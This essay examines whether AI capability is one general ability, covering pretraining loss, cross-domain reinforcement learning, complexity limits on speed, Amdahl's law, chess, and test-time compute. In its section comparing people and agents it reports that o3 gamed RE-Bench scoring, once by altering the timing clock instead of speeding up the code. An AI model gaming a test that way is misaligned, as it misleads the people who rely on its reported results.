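If general intelligence is one capacity, raising it should improve seemingly unrelated skills. If it is a bundle of abilities, training in mathematics might help with programming but do little for law. Training experiments test this better than comparisons of finished models do, because a company that can afford to work on one skill can usually afford to work on the others too. Psychologists have trained people with memory and attention exercises and found almost no improvement in dissimilar skills. The experiment is much cleaner with machines, because researchers can copy a model exactly, train each copy on something different and compare the results.

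Ordinary training provides evidence too, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about whether pretraining loss measures general intelligence.

### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a held-out text probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, which average to a loss of 0.84. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.3, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 60%, 90% and 30% would have a loss of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.8.

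Any such predictor can also compress files. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, the sender can use short codes for tokens with high probability under the model and long codes for unlikely ones. A token with probability *p* needs −log₂ *p* bits, so the three tokens in the example need 1, 0.32 and 2.32 bits. Arithmetic coding makes fractions of a bit possible by encoding the whole text as one long number. The receiver runs the same model, gets the same probabilities and reverses the process. Conversely, a program that compresses a text to L bits has in effect given that text a probability of 2^−L. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to compressing text better.

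Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a megabyte of English news published a year after the release of the models he used, Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip needed 3.03, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which has a language of its own, the larger model still needed 1.87. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, and even the smallest takes up 600 megabytes, so this method would not save disk space on a single news file.

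Training a model to predict text rewards thousands of abilities at once, because text contains the products of nearly every kind of human thought. A model that can follow a proof will better predict its next line, and one that knows some law will better predict the text of a court judgment.

### The case for a single number

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argues that developers do not design a language model's abilities one by one. Pretraining creates them in latent form, and later training mostly draws them out. OpenAI has tracked its models' loss on held-out data for years, and Pachocki links its values to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of reasoning written out in steps. Below 0.8, models gained what he calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

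These small differences compound over a text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 45%. At that rate, a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 180 million times more probable.

Pachocki's best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he wrote that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The timing fits the overall trend in loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

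Smaller models also improve predictably with more pretraining. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. As a hypothetical example, if a model scores 37% on a test and each tenfold increase in the budget halves the logarithm of accuracy, models trained with 10 and 100 times the budget would score 61% and 78%.

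Pachocki suggests that a measure based on perplexity could become a "shared benchmark for general intelligence", and he lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reprints:

- Companies test on different data and train on different mixtures, so their numbers are hard to compare.
- The loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Reasoning in written steps makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.
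- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach the floor Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

Companies can deal with the comparison problem if they cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), and reported a loss of 0.819. The unknown floor is a harder problem. If a drop of 0.01 means a larger gain in intelligence at low losses than at high ones, the loss ranks models but does not measure how much more intelligent one is than another. Lewis makes the same complaint about the ECI.

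The matches between loss and ability were also made in hindsight, and Pachocki agrees that nobody could have predicted them. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together, but doubts that one caused the other, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. OpenAI also took the test data from its own codebase, which is a narrow source for a measure of general intelligence. Developers have been training models more heavily on code, so loss on code could have fallen faster than loss on other text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

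### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using loss as a limit was that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan supported this by comparing loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the index, Anthropic took over Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. IT之家 reported these figures for four OpenAI models:

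| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes of their curves can be compared, not the values.

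The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models without the long reasoning stage, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Lower loss still seems to bring higher scores when the later training is similar, though these are only two models and they differ in other ways.

GPT-4.5 was nevertheless a disappointment when it came out in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 is four points ahead of Claude 3.6 overall. If he is right about coding, better pretraining raised the average without putting the model ahead in the skill OpenAI's customers most wanted. OpenAI then pretrained GPT-5 with less computing power than it had used for GPT-4.5.

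Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of benchmark scores grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Newer benchmarks may exaggerate this acceleration, as Lewis suspects, but even steady progress would count against the view that loss alone measures capability.

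Pachocki can reply that reinforcement learning only drew out abilities that pretraining had already put into GPT-4o. On that view, the loss measures potential, and o1 realised more of it than GPT-4o did. This would save the idea of a single underlying quantity but make it harder to test, because nobody can tell how much potential a model has left until someone finds a way to use it.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

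Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, put a number on the disagreement. He used models whose parameters anyone can download, so that he could measure their loss himself. His sample was 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text that was too recent for any of them to have trained on, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenisers. He then fitted this formula:

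ECI score = constant + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

*c* is the yearly rise in score for models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The estimate is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best downloadable reasoning models gained overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

Ivanov's main conclusion is that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that developers would keep improving their later training at the same pace. They might put much more effort into it if they could no longer improve pretraining, and Ivanov is unsure whether his result would hold for the leading companies' closed models in those conditions. Developers could also evade the limit with a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero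 probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

The estimate suggests that about half of the recent gain in general scores came with lower loss. The other half came from other sources, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when a model is in use, and probably tuning towards popular benchmarks. Ivanov compared finished models, so he could not separate the effects of these other sources.

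He did test the objection about code. He measured loss on three mixtures of data (web text, code and miscellaneous material), and models that predicted one mixture well also predicted the others well. Choosing a different mixture hardly changed his estimate, although the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. This is some of the best evidence that better pretraining improves prediction on all kinds of data.

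### Training in one field and testing in others

A higher ECI score after reinforcement learning could mean that the training improved a general ability, or that developers trained the model separately on mathematics, programming, science and the other fields the benchmarks cover. Several groups have tried to find out which by training a model in only one field.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used two versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. One was only pretrained, and the other had also been tuned by Alibaba to follow instructions. The researchers trained copies on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles, usually with about 10,000 problems, and rewarded correct answers. The table gives the results of mathematical training on either competition problems or Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

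| Starting model | Extra training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Two programming tests, average | Two puzzle tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | None | 56.4% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Pretrained only | Competition problems | 76.0% | 60.6% | 24.1% |
| Pretrained only | Countdown | 67.2% | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| Tuned | None | 69.0% | 72.9% | 20.8% |
| Tuned | Competition problems | 72.6% | 65.8% | 27.3% |
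| Tuned | Countdown | 72.4% | 70.5% | 26.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that mathematical training helps with puzzles and hurts programming, but some of the gains on puzzles may have a more mundane explanation. The pretrained model solved only 0.27% of one set of grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and owns what. It solved 21% after mathematical training and 31% after training on programming. The pretrained model probably could already solve some of these puzzles and learned to give its answers in the expected form, since programming exercises are unlikely to have taught it logic from nothing.

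The losses in programming may also be partly due to the format of the model's answers. After training on competition problems, the pretrained model improved from 70% to 82% on one programming test and fell from 65% to 39% on the other. A real loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues found that training on code made the pretrained model's output so rigid that the grader could not always find its answers to other questions.

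Li and colleagues trained the pretrained model only on puzzles about an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Its score on mathematics rose from 56% to 68%, about level with the tuned model. The puzzles contain no algebra or geometry, so they can't have taught the model any mathematical facts. It had learned to state answers properly, become better at reasoning one step at a time, or both, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. But training the tuned model on grid puzzles lowered its score at Countdown from 24% to 2%.

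Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran a better controlled version with six fields:

- mathematics;
- programming;
- science;
- logic puzzles;
- simulation, which means predicting what a piece of code will do without running it;
- questions about tables of data.

Researchers gave pretrained models further training on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time, and on a mixture of all six, then tested them on 13 tasks. To reduce the effect of answer formats on the scores, they continued each run until its scores stopped rising, and they used models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger models followed instructions better from the start, but the pattern of results was much the same for both sizes.

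The model improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on other fields, but it improved appreciably at logic, simulation and tables only when it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three. In the familiar fields, reinforcement learning mostly draws out what the model already knows, as Pachocki says. In the unfamiliar ones, it seems to teach something new, which doesn't carry over to other fields.

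For each run, the researchers kept the model version with the best average score across all 13 tasks. That choice favours broad improvement, which makes the failures in logic, simulation and tables more convincing. They also found that training only on harder examples raised scores within a field but reduced transfer to others. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reaches the same view of which fields benefit, reporting that abstract logic shows "minimal cross-domain benefit". However, it draws on multi-field studies like these and adds little independent evidence.

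Working habits may transfer better than knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes models that could write and run code while answering. They were trained only on mathematics problems but also used the tool effectively in a range of other reasoning tasks. Running a short program to check a step is useful in many subjects, much as the strategies children learn at school can help them with unfamiliar problems. The transfer was partly due to the researchers, who designed the tool's interface and the rewards to encourage it.

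Goldfeder and colleagues argued that tasks compete for a model's capacity, and some results here support this. The pretrained Qwen model scored 77% at Countdown after training on Countdown alone, but 54% after training on Countdown and competition problems together. But Cheng and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of all six fields, and competition between tasks didn't prevent these from beating the best comparable open models over 17 tasks, by 7.9% at the smaller size and 6.7% at the larger.

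### One knob, or training on everything at once

Improving pretraining raises abilities more broadly than reinforcement learning does. Models with better pretraining predict both code and news more accurately, and they gain abilities that nobody had set out to build. Reinforcement learning in one field helps in other fields that pretraining has covered well, but it does little in the rest and sometimes harms performance.

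But a pretraining run trains a model on mathematics, law, cookery and almost everything else people have written about, all at once. If scores then rise in every field, the model may have gained a general ability, or it may have improved at each field by practising it. In both cases, which correspond to the "deep" and "contingent" worlds that Epoch AI describes, the developer has a single control that raises all the scores. Schooling raises people's scores on many tests, and this is hard to interpret because schooling also trains many things at once.

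To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove nearly all the law from the training text, pretrain a small model and a much larger one on the rest, and give both the same short legal textbook. If the larger model learned law from it much faster, pretraining on other subjects would have improved its ability to learn, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. If it had no advantage, much of the apparent generality of large models would come from the breadth of their training text.

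The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models that are small by the standards of 2026, each given a few thousand reinforcement learning examples. Leading companies use much larger models and far more examples. If one of them trained a large model by reward on mathematics alone and its work in law or medicine also improved, by more than a better answer format could explain, that would be good evidence for one capacity. If developers kept a model's pretraining fixed and found that further reinforcement learning soon stopped helping, Pachocki would be right that the loss sets how far a model can go. OpenAI had not reached such a limit with o3, which scored well above o1 at nearly the same loss.

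The reasoning models o1 and o3 also use much more computing time on each answer than GPT-4o does, so what they learned explains only part of the difference.

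## What more speed and more thinking time buy

A developer can let a model work longer on each question, or run it on faster hardware, without changing what the model has learned. The idea of speed superintelligence, a human-like mind that runs much faster than ours, depends on how much the extra thinking time helps. Critics object that a mind running 1,000 times faster would not be 1,000 times better at unrelated problems.

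A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish a purely mental task in a thousandth of the time. But people usually call a mind better because it can solve harder problems, and how much harder those problems can be depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size.

### What a thousandfold speed-up does to different problems

Two similar calculations show how much this can vary. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, and both calculations have more than six billion terms for a 13-by-13 grid, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant of such a grid in only about 1,500 steps, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of rows. Nobody has found a similar shortcut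 for permanents.

Suppose a computer can just manage size 13 in the time available, and engineers then make it 1,000 times faster.

| How the work grows with size n | Example | Largest size after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| n | Reading n pages | 13,000 |
| n² | Comparing every pair of n items | about 411 |
| n³ | Calculating a determinant with the shortcut | 130 |
| 2^n | Trying every possible selection from n items | about 23 |
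| n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) | Adding up every term of a permanent | 15 |

A computer that is a thousand times faster can compute the determinant of a grid with ten times as many rows in the same time, because the work grows with the cube of the number of rows and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. When each added item doubles the work, it can handle only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Another thousandfold speed-up would add about ten more.

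These figures are exact for computations, but nobody knows how the work grows for a task such as writing a good law. They also hold only if the faster machine keeps using the same method.

### A better method for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the best-known example of a problem that seemed to need exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies with each added element. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition, or clause, joins up to three simple statements with "or", such as "Ann works on Monday, or Bob works on Monday, or Carol does not work on Tuesday". With n true-or-false variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Computer scientists care about 3-SAT because they can turn any problem whose solutions are easy to check into a 3-SAT problem, although the translation sometimes makes it much larger.

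Methods faster than trying every combination have existed for decades. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, the record in August 2026 was a method whose running time grows as about 1.307^n, where n is the number of variables. With that method, a thousandfold speed-up allows about 26 more variables in the same time, because 1.307^26 is roughly 1,000.

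In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that for some constant c > 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If it is true, researchers might keep finding faster methods, but the worst-case time would still grow exponentially with n.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof by an AI model that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Leaving out smaller factors, the running time is 2 raised to the power of a constant times n × (log log n) / √(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks as n grows, so it eventually falls below any proposed c. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 at 65,536 variables, 1/2 at 2^256 variables and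 about 1/5 at 2^4096.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from in Anthropic's version. In outline:

1. Divide the formula into K groups. Any two groups may share variables, and their answers have to agree on the values of these.
2. Rewrite the tests for agreement as a sum of terms, some with minus signs, so that each term is cheap to calculate in its own order.
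3. Merge the groups within each term, which leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, and repeat.

Each extra level of this process squares the number of groups the method can handle, from 16 to 256 to 65,536, and divides the exponent by about √2. After L levels, the number of groups is 2^(2^L) and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2^L). Shrinking the exponent to a tenth therefore takes seven levels and about 2^128 groups.

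Those numbers make the method useless in practice. Majdoddin improved it and calculated the input size at which it would first beat the best known methods. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, that size is about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, he estimates that the number of variables needed has more than two billion digits. He also shows that changing the constants would not be enough, because a broad class of versions of the method, including all the known ones, could not help below about 2^6000 variables.

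For any formula that someone could write down, a thousandfold speed-up still adds about 26 variables, while the new method adds none. For large enough formulas, the new method gains more than any fixed speed-up could. It is a clear example, though only in principle, of a better idea achieving something that speed alone could not.

The model's speed may have helped it find the idea. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or about 10 million words. A person would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to say that many words aloud. People could find the idea too. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler 18-page proof a month later. They used ChatGPT extensively but said that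 the main ideas were their own.

### How much of the wall is left

The refutation of ETH weakens the argument that some problems are hard by nature and would therefore be hard for a superintelligence too, at least for problems whose hardness is only conjectured. Hundreds of studies relied on ETH, which failed after 27 years. Some experts had expected this. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated.

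Most of the hardness remains, however. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying on an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, which they prove equivalent to the statement that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict it. Many results that depended on ETH still hold under this conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through every junction of a road map without bridges takes about 2^(n^0.5) steps in the worst case. Under the older conjecture, the bound is 2^(n^0.49), or the same with any other fixed power below 0.5.

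The new algorithms also leave many other problems as hard as before. Fortnow notes that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for another group of problems. The new method helps choose the fewest junctions for cameras so that every road has a camera on at least one end. But if the chosen junctions must also form one connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n × log n variables for n junctions. The new method saves a factor of only about √(log n) in the exponent, so the extra variables add more running time than the method saves.

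Mathematicians can also prove that a problem is hard, and no better idea will then make it easy. In November 2026 an internal Claude model proved a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. According to NDTV, the result means that no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a grid of numbers in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. A superintelligence that used only those operations would face the same limit.

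No one knows whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, a question called P versus NP. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer were yes, 3-SAT would behave more like the determinant than the permanent in the table, and a fast mind would gain far more from its speed. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

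Even that would matter less in practice than it seems, because these results concern the worst case and, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, the hardest cases may never come up. Programs for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, routinely solve formulas with millions of variables that come from checking computer chips. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a travelling salesman problem from chip design.

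### Work that has to wait

Some work cannot go faster however quickly someone thinks. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the rest. His argument leads to a formula now known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that a faster machine can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The table assumes that thinking becomes 1,000 times faster and everything else takes as long as before.

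| Share of the work that is thinking | Time for a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.01 days | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 50.05 days | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 10.09 days | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 1.10 days | 91 times |

When thinking is half of the work on a project, faster thinking alone can at most double the project's speed, so an infinitely fast mind would do hardly any better than a very fast one.

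Kevin Kelly made the same objection without the formula in a 2008 blog post, arguing that thought cannot replace experiments. He mocked as "thinkism" the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example was medicine. He argued that nobody could work out how the body ages by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary experiments have not been done. Computer simulations run faster than cells, but researchers still have to check them against real cells.

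*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways a superintelligence could speed up experiments. It could run each one faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, or choose more useful ones. Laboratories already use robots to test thousands of chemicals in parallel. The reply also suggests that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would need a thousand to learn.

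If that is right, choosing better experiments would speed up research much more than thinking faster would. Suppose thinking takes 10% of a project's time and experiments take the other 90%. Thinking 1,000 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.1 times faster. If the thinker also needed only a tenth as many experiments, the project would go about 11 times faster. A fast thinker has more time to plan each experiment, so speed may bring some of this gain indirectly.

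Nobody has measured how far planning can replace experiments, and the evidence in *Think Twice* is mixed. The reply points out that people can recognise Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits, but they can do so only because they have already seen portraits of him, so most of the information was already in their heads. The Second World War is a better example. The reply estimates that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, as governments spent heavily and scientists worked together in large teams. The figure is subjective, as the reply acknowledges, and work on radar and jet engines had started before the war. Even taken at face value, a speedup of three or four times is closer to what Amdahl's law predicts for a mixture of thought and experiment than to a thousandfold speedup.

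Kelly's argument is strongest for experiments that have to happen in sequence. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, and parallel laboratories do not help if the design of the second trial depends on the result of the first. AI research also has to wait for its experiments, which compete for limited computing power.

### Thinking time in chess

Researchers can measure the value of thinking time directly in chess by letting a program think longer and counting how many more games it wins. In a 2013 study, Diogo Ferreira had the program Houdini play at search depths from 6 to 20 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). Each extra half-move added about 66 rating points on average.

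If looking one half-move further ahead doubles the time needed, a player with a thousand times as much time can look ten half-moves further. This adds about 660 rating points, enough to score about 98% against the slower version. The gain is nearly as large as the 700-point gap between Magnus Carlsen and the best programs, so speed alone can make a large difference in chess. It is much smaller for today's strongest programs, which draw most of their games against opponents of similar strength.

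A chess program that evaluates positions better can win while examining far fewer of them. In 2018 Google DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had about 30 times as much thinking time. The comparison is not entirely fair, since AlphaZero ran on special hardware and did more computation on each position.

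Andy Jones measured a similar trade-off in 2021 with AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, a simpler board game. A program trained with ten times as much computing power needed only about a fifteenth as much computation during a game to play equally well.

Human chess players depend even less on thinking time. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' ordinary ratings with their results in blitz chess, which allows about 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ordinary skill. Everyone plays worse in blitz, but the order of the players changes little. Most of the difference between a strong and a weak player seems to come from what they see quickly, and a weak player with 20 times as long to think would still miss much of it.

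### Thinking time in language models

Researchers have made similar measurements with language models on problems outside games. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model's score on a hard school mathematics competition rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in computing time. A thousandfold increase would therefore add only about three times as many points as a tenfold one. Repeated attempts also raised the score, from 74% with one attempt at each question to 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when another program picked the best of 1,000.

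Results on ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of grid puzzles, show the cost of extra thinking and how quickly better models reduce it. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, which runs the test, put the cost of the higher score at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, better training and methods allowed GPT-5.2 Pro to score 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle, a cost almost 400 times lower.

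The newer puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 gave a similar result. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at about $0.81 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for much longer, scored 45% at about $77. Deep Think cost 95 times as much for 14 more points. That may be worth paying for a single important problem, but it is poor value for everyday use.

Extra thinking can also make answers worse. In the 2025 study *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. One type of question asked how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, but added an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. Claude models that reasoned for longer were more likely to be distracted by it. The researchers chose tasks that would expose such failures, so the results do not show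 how common they are. They do show that extra time can give a flawed habit of reasoning more chances to cause errors.

### People and machines with the same hours

Giving a machine and people the same amount of time shows which of them uses it better. METR published the first careful comparison of this kind for AI research, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster or improving a small model with limited computing power. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave the same tasks to AI agents built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

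With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The experts kept learning about the problem and building on what they had tried, while the agents got a working solution quickly but made little use of the remaining time. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore have done little for these agents.

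OpenAI found much the same in April 2025 with PaperBench, a benchmark that involves reproducing the results of a published research paper from scratch. On three of the papers, o1 was ahead of researchers with PhDs at first, but they overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the best of three human attempts scored 41%, compared with 27% for o1.

Agents have since become much better at using long stretches of time. In 2025 an OpenAI model competed under the same rules as human experts in a ten-hour programming contest that OpenAI sponsored. The tasks had no perfect answer, so competitors kept improving their programs until the end. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model led early, lost the lead and regained it before one person overtook it at the last moment.

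In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. NDTV reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days. A group led by Kevin Buzzard had started the same job in 2024 with five years of funding. The comparison is not an equal one, because Claude may have benefited from the group's early work and the group aimed to build mathematical tools for others to use. Even so, the agents of 2024 stopped improving within hours, while Claude was still making progress after more than a week.

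Agents with more time can also find ways to cheat. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench. In one case it was supposed to speed up a program but instead altered the clock that timed it. Some of the score an agent gains from extra hours on tasks like these may come from cheating.

### A century in weeks, and ten thousand copies

A thousandfold speed-up would matter even with diminishing returns. At that speed, the science done from 1926 to 2026 would have taken 37 days if it had needed only thought. One such mind would do only a century of one person's thinking in that time, which is much less than a century of science, but a company that can run one can probably run many.

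Companies already use many copies at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents showed that the equations can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI said that the effort began on 1 September 2026 and announced the result a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout that week, their combined working time was about 190 years. Axios also reports a dispute involving unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so the result may also depend on human work not counted in that week.

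Many copies of a mind are not a full substitute for one fast mind. A mind 1,000 times faster can do the work of 1,000 copies in sequence, using each result in the next step. When each step depends on the one before, 1,000 copies take as long as a single copy. Amdahl's law applies here too, with p as the share of the work that the copies can divide among themselves.

Copies are most useful for trying many different approaches. In a 2024 study, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model try up to 250 times to repair each of a set of real software bugs, and checked the repairs with automatic tests. The model fixed 16% of the bugs with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. If every attempt had a 16% chance of success on every bug, 20 attempts would have fixed about 97% of them. But the model fixed some bugs easily and had almost no chance with others, however many times it tried. When the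 researchers tried to pick out the right answers without automatic tests, for example by majority vote, the gains stopped after at most several hundred attempts.

The strongest argument for speed concerns problems that need only a new idea to solve. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic balloon flight took place in 1783. People had lenses for well over a thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to show cells. Both inventions required someone to think of the right combination of existing things, not an experiment that took centuries, so a mind that tried combinations 1,000 times faster might have found them 1,000 times sooner.

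In a similar recent example from mathematics, an OpenAI model proved a 50-year-old conjecture after being instructed to share the work among as many as 64 agents. Discussing the proof in Scientific American, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that some problems with simple solutions stay unsolved because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Machines have no careers to protect, so developers can use them to work on problems that people have given up on.

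Nobody can tell in advance whether a problem remains unsolved for lack of an idea that a faster search would find. The ancients, for example, might have needed cheap cloth, wealthy patrons or a culture of experiment before anyone would build a balloon.

### Where speed is worth most

Speed helps most on problems where a mind can check its own progress without waiting for the outside world, such as proving theorems, writing software and finding security flaws in programs. Extra time also lets it look for a better method, which can help more than any amount of speed with the old one. This helps explain why the most striking results of 2026 came from mathematics.

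Speed also matters a great deal when there is an opponent. A company that designs a product in a day instead of a year can sell it before its competitors react. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program an hour before the defenders do may need no other advantage. In these cases the faster mind has an advantage even if a slower one could solve the same problems.

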